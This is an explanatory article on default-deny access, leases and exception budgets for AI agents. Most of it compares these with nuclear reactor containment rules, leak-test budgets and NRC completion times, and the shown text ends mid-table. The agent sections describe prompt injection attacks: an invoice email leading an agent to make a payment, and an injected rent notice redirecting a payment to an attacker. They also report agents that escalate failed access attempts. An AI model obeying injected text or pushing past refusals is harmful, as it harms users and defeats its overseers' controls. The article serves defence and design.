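# Default-deny permissions with budgeted exceptions for AI agents

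## How closed-by-default access works for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as reading a mailbox, editing files, querying a database or changing a server's settings, and ordinary software carries them out. Every action needs access to something, so whoever deploys the agent has to decide how much access it has, and when. One option is default-deny, a rule under which the system refuses any access that no one has expressly granted. The agent starts with a baseline, which is the access it has without any exceptions. To get anything more, it needs an exception, which gives it access to one otherwise closed resource for a stated reason, within a stated scope and until a stated end. An exception budget caps the total exceptions in a period.

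Default-deny has long been common in computer security, and some agent products now apply it to files or network traffic. Budgets, which put a numerical cap on exceptions, are much rarer for AI agents and exist mostly in proposals and simulations, although reactor operators and airlines have long limited how much equipment may be out of service and for how long.

### From the model's proposal to the enforcement point

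Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The parts that matter for access are the model, the tools and the resources. The model only produces text. The tools are programs that send an email or run a command, using credentials such as passwords, keys or tokens. The resources are the mail servers, databases and file stores that the tools connect to, which check a credential before they act on a request.

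Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The runtime, the software around the model, sends the model this request and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as "read mail" and the invoices folder. The runtime parses the text and, in a well-built system, passes the proposed call to a policy enforcement point, which is code that can permit, refuse or alter the call before it takes effect. If the policy permits the call, the tool runs with its credential. The mail server checks the credential and returns the messages, and the runtime adds them to the conversation and calls the model again.

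That last step is risky because one of the invoices may contain text telling the agent to forward the folder or pay a certain account. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if its user had given them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this plays out in the inbox case. The agent hands the injected request to a second agent that deals with finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It authenticates the caller correctly but cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

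Most agents carry written instructions not to obey injected text. Pirch and colleagues point out that these instructions only steer what the model produces, and that text arriving later can override them. Language models receive instructions and data in one stream and cannot reliably separate the two. Surapani and colleagues grant that training makes models propose unauthorised actions less often, and they count it as a useful first filter. But a trained model still complies only with some probability, which no one can verify against every hostile input, and training leaves no record of a decision for an auditor to inspect. The check therefore has to be in code that injected text cannot override. Most work on least privilege for agents puts enforcement in code, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026).

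Surapani and colleagues list six places outside the model where the check can run: beside the model, in the software that coordinates the agent's steps, in a wrapper around each tool, at a gateway in front of the tools, in the operating system's sandbox, and at the resource itself. Checks close to the model can take the task into account but are easier to bypass than checks close to the resource, which often have only the credential to go on. For example, a sandbox can stop a command that wipes a disk, but it can't determine whether sending a particular email to a particular recipient was part of the task. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several of these checks together, which seems right because each has a different weakness.

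### Why the default is closed

Default-deny is based on the principle of "fail-safe defaults", under which a system should start from no access and identify the conditions that permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder included this among eight design principles for protecting stored information in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and credited it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser.

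Their argument starts from the fact that someone will forget a rule in any large system. Suppose an administrator forgets the payroll database. Under default-deny, the system refuses everything except what is on an allowlist. Payroll isn't on the list, so the first clerk who needs it is refused, complains, and gets the rule fixed. Under default-allow, the system permits everything except what is on a denylist. Payroll isn't on that list either, so anyone can open it. Nobody complains, because people doing their normal work don't go looking for access they shouldn't have.

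Agents complicate both halves of this. An agent may well stumble on an opening that no clerk would have tried. The refusal was useful because the clerk complained, but Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) claims that agents tend to repeat or escalate failed attempts where a person would stop and think. Oso sells access controls for agents, so the claim deserves some caution. Even if it is wrong, a refusal reveals a forgotten rule only if it reaches somebody who can fix the rule.

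Least privilege, a separate principle from the same list, holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Default-deny blocks whatever no rule allows, but it doesn't limit how much the rules grant. An agent's default-deny check can work perfectly and still block almost nothing because the allowlist is too broad.

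Entries on an allowlist can also be too coarse. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a test task from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agent security. A user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct action updates standing payment number 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. In the same notice, an attacker has inserted text that tells the agent to redirect payment number 6, a music subscription, to the attacker's account. Both actions use the same tool, so an allowlist that contains only the tool's name has to permit both or refuse both.

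To measure such openings, the researchers built calls that each task did not need and recorded which ones a check would allow. They weighted each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action on funds or on a third party. The leakage score is the total weight of the unneeded calls that the check allows, divided by the total weight of all the unneeded calls. An allowlist of the right tool names scored 0.355. An allowlist that also fixed the exact arguments scored 0.002, but only someone who already knew the tasks' answers could have written it.

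### Tool, network and account privileges

What an agent can do depends on three kinds of privilege, and closing one of them does little if another stays open.

Tool privilege covers the functions an agent may call and the arguments it may pass to them. A calendar assistant might have a function for reading events but none for deleting them. Network privilege covers the destinations the agent's outgoing traffic, or egress, may reach. A coding agent might be allowed to download packages from one registry and reach no other address. Account privilege covers what the credential behind a tool can do at the resource. A reporting agent might log in to the sales database with an account that can read tables but not change anything.

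If the calendar assistant has a general command line and an administrator's password, it can delete events even without a delete function. The reporting agent cannot damage the database, but with unrestricted outbound network access it can send the entire database to a stranger. Pirch and colleagues point out that filtering web browsing achieves little if data can still leave through email, chat messages and shell commands.

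### The parts of an exception and the choices in a budget

Under default-deny, an agent needs an exception to get elevated privilege, which is any access above the baseline. A usable exception has a reason, a scope, a holder, a duration and an approver. For example, if a stuck record is blocking a company's payment queue (the reason), the on-call engineer (the approver) might let one specific run of a repair agent (the holder) write to one table of the live database (the scope) for thirty minutes (the duration).

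Leave out any part and the grant gets worse in a predictable way. Without a reason, a later reviewer cannot judge whether it was sound. Without a scope it becomes "database access". If it names no holder, the agent's helpers may inherit it. If it names no approver, there is nobody to ask afterwards. Without a duration it turns into standing access, which stays granted whether or not anyone is using it. A lease, a grant that ends by itself after a set time, avoids this without relying on anyone's memory.

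The approver need not always be a person. Surapani and colleagues would let narrow credentials and logging suffice for low-risk reads and keep human approval for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, partly because people who face too many requests start approving them mechanically. Human approval has a precedent in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, which defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before access is allowed, so that a person has a chance to judge whether it is needed.

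A budget, in turn, requires four choices.

- The unit. A budget can count exceptions, the minutes they stay open, an estimate of risk, or the money that could be lost.
- The cap, the largest total that the budget allows.
- The refill. Room may return when a lease ends, at the start of each month, or only after a review.
- What happens when the budget runs out. The system may refuse every further request, send requests to a more senior approver, or return the agent to its baseline.

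The budget's unit probably deserves the most thought, because people will try to use less of whatever it counts. If the budget counts exceptions, an engineer has a reason to ask for one broad grant instead of four narrow ones. If it counts minutes, ten minutes of full administrator rights use as much of the budget as ten minutes of reading a log. Possible loss is closer to what the owner cares about, but somebody has to estimate it. Whatever the unit, if an empty budget only produces a warning, the agent can still exceed the exposure the budget was meant to allow.

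### Why justified exceptions can add up to open access

A cap is needed even if someone has examined every exception, because exceptions can combine in ways that no single review covers. Consider a customer-support agent that collects seven exceptions over a few months. Four let it read customer records, a shared mailbox, a contracts folder, and a bug tracker. The other three let it email outside addresses, upload to a file-sharing site, and post to a partner's ticket system. Each exception had a good reason and a careful approver. But material from any of the four sources can now leave through any of the three channels, which creates twelve routes out of the company that no approver examined.

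An agent with *r* grants to read and *s* grants to send has *r* × *s* routes. *N* open grants can create up to about *N*²/4 routes, so exposure can grow with the square of the number of exceptions. Raising the cap from four grants to eight raises the maximum from four routes to sixteen.

Surapani and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, with both actions permitted. They name limits on combining permitted actions as one of the two main unsolved gaps in agent authorization. An attacker doesn't need to have any of the permissions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems built on the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting agents to tools), notes that whoever manipulates an agent gains everything its loaded tools can do.

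The problem grows over time as exceptions accumulate. An agent that gains two exceptions a week, each with a four-week lease, levels off at eight open exceptions. If none expire, it has 104 after a year. *MCP-38* lists this accumulation among its common examples, where tool servers request more permissions as they gain features and keep them after those features are removed.

A cap can block a sound request merely because earlier ones used up the budget, and a simple count treats a harmless read the same as a dangerous write. A cap also doesn't rule out any particular route, since a route needs only one source and one channel. If an owner can't accept a certain access or combination of accesses under any circumstances, the design needs a ceiling that forbids it regardless of the remaining budget.

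### How far practice is from least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites two older measurements of excess permissions, now mostly of historical interest. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, identities used 1% of their permissions. In the other measurement, 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed.

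The largest recent count of unused permissions concerns people, whose permissions agents often take over. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), joint research with Oso, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. In most applications only 4 workers in 100 took any action, so much of the 96% consists of idle accounts. Those who did act used 17% of their permissions, which is probably a better guide to how over-broad a working account is. However, the counting rule makes use look higher, because Oso treats a permission as used if someone exercises it once. A salesperson who opens one record out of 500 is counted as using the right to read them all. Both companies sell products for this problem, but even if the true figure were several times 17%, a large surplus would remain.

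It is less clear how much of that surplus passes to agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* reports that most agents lack their own identities and inherit existing permissions. Oso cites research by the security firm CyberArk in which 45% of enterprises applied the same privileged-access controls to agents as to people. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that 18% of organisations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that Amazon's AI services could assume immediately. These vendor and industry figures measure different things, so they don't combine into one estimate.

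Pirch and colleagues ran sixteen attacks against four popular open-source assistants, using recommended default settings where they could. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All sixteen succeeded against OpenClaw, the best known of the four, and seven succeeded against IronClaw, a version rewritten for security. All four assistants sent messages to people they should not have contacted, and three fetched arbitrary web addresses, so in practice their egress was open by default.

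Dedicated defences do better but still fall well short of least privilege. Sharma and colleagues tested five of them on more than 10,000 calls drawn from 97 tasks. In their standard configurations, four research systems had leakage scores between 0.08 and 0.13. Auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 0.30, although the researchers could score it only on calls that its own model did not refuse to issue. Scores varied enough between runs of the same defence that the ranking of the four research systems means little.

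Agents finished 87.6% of their ordinary tasks under a defence called Progent and 50.5% under another called AC4A, although the two leaked almost the same amount (0.103 and 0.111). Progent rewrites its allowlist as results come in, restricting a tool to the item the agent has just read. When the researchers froze the list at its starting state, leakage rose to 0.161, while the share of necessary calls it let through hardly changed. This suggests that at least some of the excess privilege in these systems can be removed with little effect on necessary calls.

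*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out a fresh set of permissions each time. An attacker can't misuse a credential that the agent never received. This advantage over human accounts doesn't depend on the model behaving well, but it does depend on the task needing little access. An agent that has to adjust the rent must have some power to change payments, and whether it can also change the music subscription payment depends on how narrowly someone drew that exception.

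## Openings in a reactor containment building

The containment building of a nuclear power plant is a heavy shell of concrete or steel around the reactor and the pipes that cool it. It is closed by default, but engineers have made many openings in it. If a cooling pipe breaks, hot water under pressure turns to steam, the pressure in the building rises, and overheated fuel may release radioactive material into the steam. The building has to hold that material in. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, allows a small amount of leakage. Its *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011), part of the federal rules for reactor licences, defines containment as "an essentially leak-tight barrier" and sets numerical limits on leakage.

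A reactor containment building needs openings for the power station to work. In many plants, steam made inside the building drives a turbine outside it, and the water has to return. Pumps and instruments need cables, and people and large equipment have to get in. EPRI's *XI.S4 (NUREG-2191 R0)*, an industry research institute's copy of NRC guidance, lists electrical and mechanical penetrations, equipment hatches and personnel air locks. Some pipes matter most during an accident, when emergency cooling water may have to pass through the wall. The NRC's *Containment Isolation System*, a guide for the agency's own reviewers, describes a system that lets fluids through in normal and emergency operation while limiting the escape of radioactive material.

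Each penetration is much like an exception, with a reason (the turbine needs steam) and a scope (one pipe of a known width). Unlike a software grant, the hole is permanent. The designers approve it once, and safety then depends on whatever can close it.

### Two barriers on each line

The basic requirements are in the General Design Criteria, Appendix A to the reactor rules. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, added them through the notice *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. Criteria 50 to 57 cover containment. The text below is the version in force on 26 August 2026, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations.

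Criterion 50 requires the whole building, including its openings, to withstand the pressure and temperature of any loss-of-coolant accident, with margin, without leaking faster than its design rate. The margin must account for energy sources left out of the calculation, limited experience of such accidents, and how conservative the calculation is. Criterion 51 requires that the boundary not become brittle and crack. Criteria 52 to 54 require the building, its seals and its isolation valves to be testable, so a working valve that nobody can test does not comply.

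Criteria 55 and 56 contain the two-barrier rule, with 55 covering lines that carry the reactor's own coolant and 56 covering lines that open directly into the building's air. Each line needs one isolation valve inside the wall and one outside. Each valve must be either locked closed or automatic, meaning it closes on a signal without anyone operating it. The outside valve must be as close to the wall as practical, because any pipe between them is an unprotected extension of the building.

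If one of two valves in series sticks open, the other can still close the line. If both close but neither seals well, air has to get past both, so the line can't leak faster than the tighter valve would alone.

A simple check valve, a flap that the flow pushes open or shut, can't serve as the automatic valve outside the wall. An automatic valve must also move to "the position that provides greater safety" when it loses power. For most lines that position is presumably closed, but a line that brings emergency cooling water to the reactor may be safer open. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default is always refusal, whereas a reactor designer has to consider what harm a closed valve would do on each line.

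The rule is looser for a pipe that neither carries reactor coolant nor opens into the building's air. The pipe's own wall separates its contents from both, so criterion 57 requires only one isolation valve outside the building, which may be automatic, locked closed or remotely operated. Main steam lines in pressurised-water reactors are an example. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Containment Failure* describes the Shearon Harris plant, where three steam pipes pass through the containment wall, each with one large valve. If a thin tube in a steam generator breaks while the fuel is damaged, radioactive material can travel down the steam pipe and out of the building, so these valves have to close within seconds.

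The criteria also allow an exception to the two-valve arrangement for a class of lines, such as instrument lines, but the designer must show that the alternative is acceptable "on some other defined basis".

### The leakage budget

Valves and seals leak a little even when they work, and many small leaks can release as much air as one hole, so the NRC limits the building's total leakage. CustomsMobile's *Appendix J to Part 50* has the current text, with the same main limits as the 2011 print.

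Engineers measure leakage as the percentage, by weight, of the building's original air that escapes in 24 hours. L<sub>a</sub> is the maximum allowable leakage rate at P<sub>a</sub>, the peak pressure calculated for the design accident. L<sub>a</sub> differs between plants and is part of each plant's operating licence. Testing at accident pressure matters because a seal that holds at normal pressure may fail when the pressure rises.

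Under Appendix J, plants can choose Option A, which has fixed schedules and limits, or Option B, which bases the schedule on how well the equipment has performed. The structure is clearer in Option A.

| Test | What it measures | Limit | Schedule under Option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Leakage from the whole building | Below 0.75 L<sub>a</sub> at peak pressure | Three tests in each inspection interval |
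| Type B | Leakage at seals, hatches, air locks and electrical penetrations | Below 0.60 L<sub>a</sub>, combined with Type C | At most two years apart for most items; every six months for air locks |
| Type C | Leakage through isolation valves | Below 0.60 L<sub>a</sub>, combined with Type B | At each refuelling, at most two years apart |

All the tested penetrations and valves share a single leakage budget of 0.60 L<sub>a</sub>. Option A sets no general cap on the number of openings, and an extra pipe is acceptable if the total leakage stays under that amount. A badly worn valve uses more of the budget than a good one, whatever its purpose, while in a simple count of exceptions the two would be equal.

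The total can exclude leakage from a valve sealed by water or another fluid, provided that the valve meets its own limit and the sealing system holds enough fluid for at least 30 days at slightly above accident pressure. This exclusion is reasonable, but a valve could be excluded by mistake, which would make the total too low.

### How four valves can use up the allotment

One plant's testing programme, in a document on the NRC website, sets L<sub>a</sub> at 0.1% of the building's steam and air per day, at a pressure of 47 pounds per square inch above atmospheric. If the building held 100 tonnes of steam and air at that pressure, L<sub>a</sub> would be 100 kilograms a day, and the allotment for penetrations and valves under Option A would be 60 kilograms a day.

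Now suppose that the plant has 150 lines and seals to test. On 146 of them the leaks are tiny and come to 20 kilograms a day altogether. The other four have worn valves and leak 15, 12, 9 and 5 kilograms a day, which makes 41. The total is

20 + 15 + 12 + 9 + 5 = 61 kilograms a day,

so the plant has overspent by a kilogram. Fewer than 3 in 100 of the openings account for two thirds of the leakage. Even the worst valve uses only a quarter of the allotment, so an inspector who looked at each valve by itself might well have passed all four. If the crew refits the worst one and its leak falls from 15 kilograms to 1, the total drops to 47 and the plant has 13 kilograms in hand.

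Only repairs restore this budget. It does not reset each month, so a valve that leaked last year counts against it until somebody fixes the valve.

The same plant has two leakage limits for the whole building. The leakage that testers find must be below 1.0 L<sub>a</sub>, or 100 kilograms a day in this example. Before the plant returns to a state that requires containment, leakage must be no more than 0.75 L<sub>a</sub>, or 75 kilograms a day. The 25-kilogram gap allows for the seals to age before the next test. An agent's budget could also have two limits, with a stricter one for renewing its permissions than for triggering an alarm between renewals.

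### Keeping the tests honest

A leak test is easy to pass if the crew prepares the valve first, so Option A requires the crew to close each valve in the normal way, with no practice runs beforehand and no extra tightening afterwards. Nobody may make repairs or adjustments between the inspection that precedes a whole-building test and the test itself, so that the test measures the building's leakage as it stood. If the testers find a leak bad enough to spoil the test, they stop the test, measure and repair the leak, and report both the repair and the change in leakage.

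The local and whole-building tests are checks on each other, since the whole-building test can reveal a leak at a weld that isn't on any list of penetrations. After reviewing tests at San Onofre, Kewaunee and Monticello, the NRC reported in a 1985 notice that many utilities were misinterpreting how the two tests relate.

If someone opens an air lock while the plant needs containment, the crew must test it within three days. If openings are frequent, the crew must test it at least once every three days during that period. If the plant fails one periodic test of the whole building, the NRC reviews and approves the schedule for later tests. After two failures in a row, the plant must repeat the test at every refuelling shutdown or about every 18 months, whichever comes first, until it passes twice in a row.

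Option B instead allows longer intervals between tests after a good record. At one plant that uses it, the NRC allowed up to 15 years between whole-building tests, from April 1992 to April 2007. The 2011 text of Option A required three such tests in each ten-year period. Longer intervals reduce costs and downtime, but they rely more on past performance, which is weak evidence about a fault that has just appeared.

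If a plant's leakage exceeds L<sub>a</sub>, the operator must assess whether the result is reportable. Federal regulations require the operator to notify the NRC within eight hours if a principal safety barrier is seriously degraded, and to submit a written report within 60 days of discovery. The next section covers how long a reactor may keep running with a faulty valve.

### Opening a closed path on purpose

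Operators sometimes need to open a valve that is supposed to stay closed, for example to take a sample or run a test. The NRC's standard technical specifications, the model text behind many plants' operating limits, allow this intermittently and under administrative controls. A dedicated operator stands at the valve's controls and stays in continuous communication with the control room. If the control room calls for isolation, that operator must close the valve rapidly, though there is no general time limit in seconds.

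Keeping an operator at an open path, in contact with the control room, is the closest thing in containment practice to a temporary exception for an agent. The arrangement has a scope, a named holder and a way to end it at once. It has no timer, so it isn't a lease in the sense used here, and it works only while the operator pays attention and the line to the control room stays open. Staffing also usefully limits how many such paths can be open together, even though no rule sets a number, because each one takes up a person and a plant has few people to spare. Software that approves exceptions automatically has no such limit unless someone adds one.

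The model text excludes large purge valves from this provision. These valves sit on wide ducts that exchange the building's air with the air outside, so an open purge line during an accident would be a direct route to the environment. They must stay closed while the plant needs containment, even under supervision. Smaller purge and vent valves may open for specified purposes, such as controlling pressure or making the air fit for people to enter. Some plants have also limited the hours per year that purge valves may be open, which is a true exception budget measured in hours.

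In September 1978 the NRC learned that Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey was routinely venting its containment to reduce pressure. According to an NRC letter, the operators had sometimes done this while overriding a radiation monitor signal that should have kept the valves closed. They pressed two reset buttons, which allowed six valves in the vent and purge systems to open with the signal still present. The designers had included the override so that operators could work certain safety equipment by hand after an accident. Salem's operators were using it for convenience in routine work, which is a risk with any emergency exception that nobody reviews.

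A change made for one safety function can disable another. The NRC's *Deficient Operator Actions Following Dual Function Valve Failures* describes a test at the Dresden 3 reactor in February 1983, when a valve that supplied emergency cooling water failed to open. The staff opened it by hand and disconnected its power so that it would stay open. But the valve was also a containment isolation valve, and it could no longer isolate the containment. The reason for the change was sound, and the person who approved it was probably thinking about cooling. An approver needs to know everything that a closed path protects, whether in a reactor or in a company's network.

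### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

During the accident at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the valves could close, but the signal to close them came too late.

A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system stuck open, and coolant poured through it into a drain tank inside containment. The tank overfilled, a disc designed to burst under pressure gave way, and water ran into the sump at the bottom of the building. The sump pumps started automatically and sent the water through the wall to tanks in the auxiliary building. Containment isolation depended on high pressure in the building, but the leak was too slow to raise the pressure enough, so the path stayed open until operators switched off the pumps. Containment was not isolated until hours after the accident began.

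The sump water that left containment in those first minutes pointed to a problem with the isolation logic, but it carried relatively little radioactivity because the worst damage to the fuel came later. More radioactivity escaped afterwards through the system that takes coolant out of containment, purifies it and returns it, which the operators kept using because they thought they needed it.

The NRC responded with a programme of changes for all plants. One item, "isolation dependability", appears in the NRC's *Task II.E.4*, and the agency issued the requirements through NUREG-0737. Plants had to trigger isolation from more than one kind of signal, so that a slow leak would be noticed even if pressure stayed low. They had to lower the pressure at which isolation began to the minimum compatible with normal operation. They had to sort the systems that cross the wall into essential and non-essential,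 and isolate the non-essential ones automatically. Purge and vent valves had to close on a high-radiation signal.

NUREG-0737 also requires that clearing an isolation signal not reopen any valve by itself. An operator has to reopen each path deliberately. Otherwise, one button press at the end of an alarm could reopen every path at once, including those that nobody still needed. Similarly, an agent platform that suspends all exceptions during an incident can either restore the old grants together afterwards or require each one to be requested again. The rule adopted after Three Mile Island favours requiring new requests.

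### What the 2025–2026 rewrite has changed

The NRC is rewriting most of its regulations, but the requirements above were still in force in late August 2026. CustomsMobile's amendment history for Appendix J ends in July 2024, before the rewrite began.

Two executive orders are behind the current changes. One, from April 2025, directed the NRC to give its regulations expiry dates, after which a rule would lapse unless the NRC extended it. The NRC read the order narrowly. In its proposal in the Federal Register (2025), it said the order did not cover rules necessary to protect public health and safety or the standards that licence holders must meet. Those categories include the vast majority of its regulations, and the NRC gave expiry dates mainly to outdated or unused rules.

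Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, goes much further. It gave the NRC 18 months to complete a wholesale revision, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The NRC has confirmed that it will re-examine the requirements in Part 50, which include the containment rules. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page package of 17 measures. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* lists the main targets as the definition of construction, emergency preparedness, quality assurance, siting, licence renewal, fuel and alternatives to prescriptive rules. The list does not include isolation valves or leak tests. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said he was aiming for a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

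One measure could still affect containment indirectly. Under the 50.59 rule, an operator may make some changes to a plant without prior NRC approval if they don't raise risk by more than a minimal amount. The proposal would let operators use quantitative risk results to show that a change meets this limit, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. That might make it easier to alter an isolation arrangement based on a calculation, but this would depend on the final wording and on how the NRC reviews such calculations.

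Applicants for new reactors can already take another route under Part 53, which the NRC affirmed in March 2026. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 is voluntary and lets applicants propose their own risk measures and performance targets. A separate rule, which the NRC finalised in October 2026, lets applicants reuse test data from reactors built under the energy and defence departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that some commenters objected that those programmes have different containment protocols, and that the agency replied that the rule doesn't change any requirement an applicant must meet.

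Nieh has also criticised exemptions, the case-by-case departures that reactor developers seek when a rule doesn't fit their design. He called them "inefficient" and "not predictable", and wants optional frameworks that would reduce the need for them. He has a point, since a rule that nearly every applicant needs an exemption from is probably a bad baseline. But an exemption leaves a record of who departed from the rule and why, and that record may be lost if the general rule is loosened instead.

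## Time limits for reactors and aircraft with equipment out of service

Reactors and airliners have more safety equipment than they need on an ordinary day, partly because some of it will be broken or under test at any given time. The rules require this equipment to work but allow operation without a particular item for a limited time. The baseline is a plant or aircraft in full working order, and the exception is permission to run without one item. That permission is a lease because it expires. Reactor operators can calculate the time limit from risk, whereas airlines look it up in a list.

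### When a reactor pump fails

The technical specifications in every US power reactor's licence include limiting conditions for operation. NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template its staff complete when a plant's operator requests calculated time limits, defines these as "the lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". If the plant falls below one, the operator must shut down or take the remedial action the specifications allow. The time allowed for that action is called the completion time.

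In the template's example, one subsystem, say one of two emergency cooling pumps, has stopped working, and the crew has a completion time of seven days to restore it. If the crew doesn't, the reactor must be in mode 3 within 6 hours and in mode 5 within 36 hours, both counted from the end of the seven days. In a pressurised-water reactor, mode 3 is shut down but still hot, and mode 5 is shut down and cold. The crew can call off the shutdown if it fixes the pump in the meantime.

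The second pump can still do the job during those seven days, but it has no backup. Designers normally have to show that a safety system still works if any one part fails, but the NRC typically suspends that requirement while a completion time is running. If the second pump fails too, the plant loses the function and must shut down or take whatever action the specifications prescribe for that case.

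The rule for a faulty containment isolation valve is different, because the operator can make the plant safe without repairing the valve. Most specifications require the operator to close off the affected pipe within the completion time and then check periodically that it is still closed.

Shutting down a reactor when equipment breaks can be riskier than continuing to run it, because the reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown and the broken item may be part of the system that removes that heat. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), the agency's guide to changing completion times, suggests that operators compare the two risks in such cases. It also warns against using a large shutdown risk to justify a longer completion time without first looking for ways to reduce that risk.

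### Calculating the limit from risk

The original completion times came from operating experience, some knowledge of risk and engineering judgement. They are usually standard periods such as 8, 24 or 72 hours, or 7 or 14 days. An operator that wants a longer time can support its request with a probabilistic risk assessment. The assessment models how equipment failures, human errors, fires, floods and other events could combine to damage the reactor's fuel, and estimates how often each combination would occur. The sum of these estimates is the core-damage frequency.

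The calculation for one outage is

added risk = (core-damage frequency with the item out − baseline frequency) × duration.

Suppose that losing the pump raises the frequency from 2 to 10 in 100,000 per year. The rise is 8 in 100,000 per year, and seven days is 7/365 of a year, so the outage adds

8/100,000 × 7/365 ≈ 1.5 in a million

to the probability of core damage. If the limit is one in a million, the pump may be out for 1/80 of a year, or about 4.6 days. A seven-day completion time would exceed the limit. Since the NRC prefers standard periods, the operator would probably have to settle for 72 hours.

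The baseline in this formula is a plant with its usual amount of equipment out for maintenance. An operator may instead use a baseline with no equipment out for maintenance, but must explain that choice.

Operators make the same calculation for a large early release, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. Under the NRC's 2011 guide, each use of a permanently changed completion time should add less than 1 in a million to the probability of core damage and less than 1 in 10 million to the probability of a large early release. The limits can be ten times higher for a one-time change if the operator takes effective steps to offset the risk, such as testing the backup pump before starting work on the other one. The guide's second revision, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), added guidance on defence in depth,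 the use of several independent layers of protection.

The NRC treats the 2011 limits as approximate. It tells operators not to base requests on the risk model alone, because no model includes failures that nobody has thought of. An operator must also show that the plant keeps enough redundancy and safety margin, identify dangerous combinations of outages, and have a programme for catching any it missed.

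The guide is less strict about errors in the risk model when only a completion time changes, on the grounds that most errors affect the frequencies before and after the change in similar ways. An error that adds the same amount to both frequencies does cancel when one is subtracted from the other. But if the true frequencies are 4 and 20 in 100,000 instead of 2 and 10, the difference doubles, and the permitted time falls from 4.6 days to 2.3.

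### How separate outages add up

Technical specifications don't usually limit how often an operator can use a completion time. An operator could keep every outage within the one-in-a-million limit and still build up a lot of risk over a year. So the NRC also looks at yearly risk, which depends on how often the equipment is out of service and for how long.

The guide doesn't add the single-outage figures for items that are out at different times, because each figure describes a separate event, but the yearly figures do add up. If the pump is out three times a year for four days each time, each outage adds about 0.9 in a million and the year's total is about 2.6 in a million. Each outage is within the single-outage limit, so only the yearly figure shows the accumulated risk.

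When two items are out of service together, the operator has to assess them as one configuration, because adding their separate risks can badly understate the danger if one item is the backup for the other. The same problem arose with the support agent's grants, which looked harmless separately but combined into routes out of the company.

Longer completion times also make it more likely that outages will overlap by accident. Suppose two items in different systems are each out of service for 7 days a year, at random times. On average they are out together for 7 × 7/365 days a year, or about three hours. If each is out for 30 days a year, the overlap grows to about two and a half days, roughly 18 times as long. The NRC expects the effect on average risk to be small, but the risk during the overlap can be large.

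### Completion times that change with the plant

A fixed completion time is the same no matter what else is broken. In 2006 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade body, published NEI 06-09, a method for calculating the time from the plant's actual condition. NRC staff approved it with conditions in 2007, and the approved version is NEI 06-09-A. Operators in the programme can use the calculated time, which the NRC calls a risk-informed completion time.

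The original fixed time limit, or "front stop", remains, so the crew in the pump example still has seven days without using the programme. To go beyond that, the operator must calculate how long the plant can run in its present condition before the added probability of core damage reaches 10 in a million, or that of a large early release reaches 1 in a million. The time allowed can't exceed 30 days, the "back stop".

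For the pump, the core-damage limit alone would allow about 46 days, but the backstop cuts this to 30. The backstop takes effect first whenever the rise in core-damage frequency is below about 12 in 100,000 per year, unless the release limit is stricter. The operator therefore can't leave the pump broken indefinitely, even if the calculated risk is very small.

The operator has to recalculate the deadline when the plant changes for the worse. Suppose a diesel generator fails on day 12 and the core-damage frequency jumps to 50 in 100,000 per year. The pump outage has already added about 2.6 in a million. On a running total, the remaining 7.4 in a million would last less than six more days, which would move the deadline from day 30 to about day 18. After an unexpected failure, the operator has at most 12 hours to recalculate, or less if the fixed completion time is shorter. It must also recalculate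 before deliberately taking anything else out of service. If the new deadline has already passed, the shutdown clocks start.

The operator must also consider why the pump failed. If the cause was a bad batch of oil, the other pump may fail soon too. If the crew hasn't finished checking for a shared fault when the fixed time ends, it must either include the higher chance of a shared failure in the calculation or take extra measures to protect the equipment that still works.

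Other limits apply to the programme as well. The table compares them with the 2011 guide's limits for ordinary completion times.

| Limit | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Added by one outage under a permanent completion time | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
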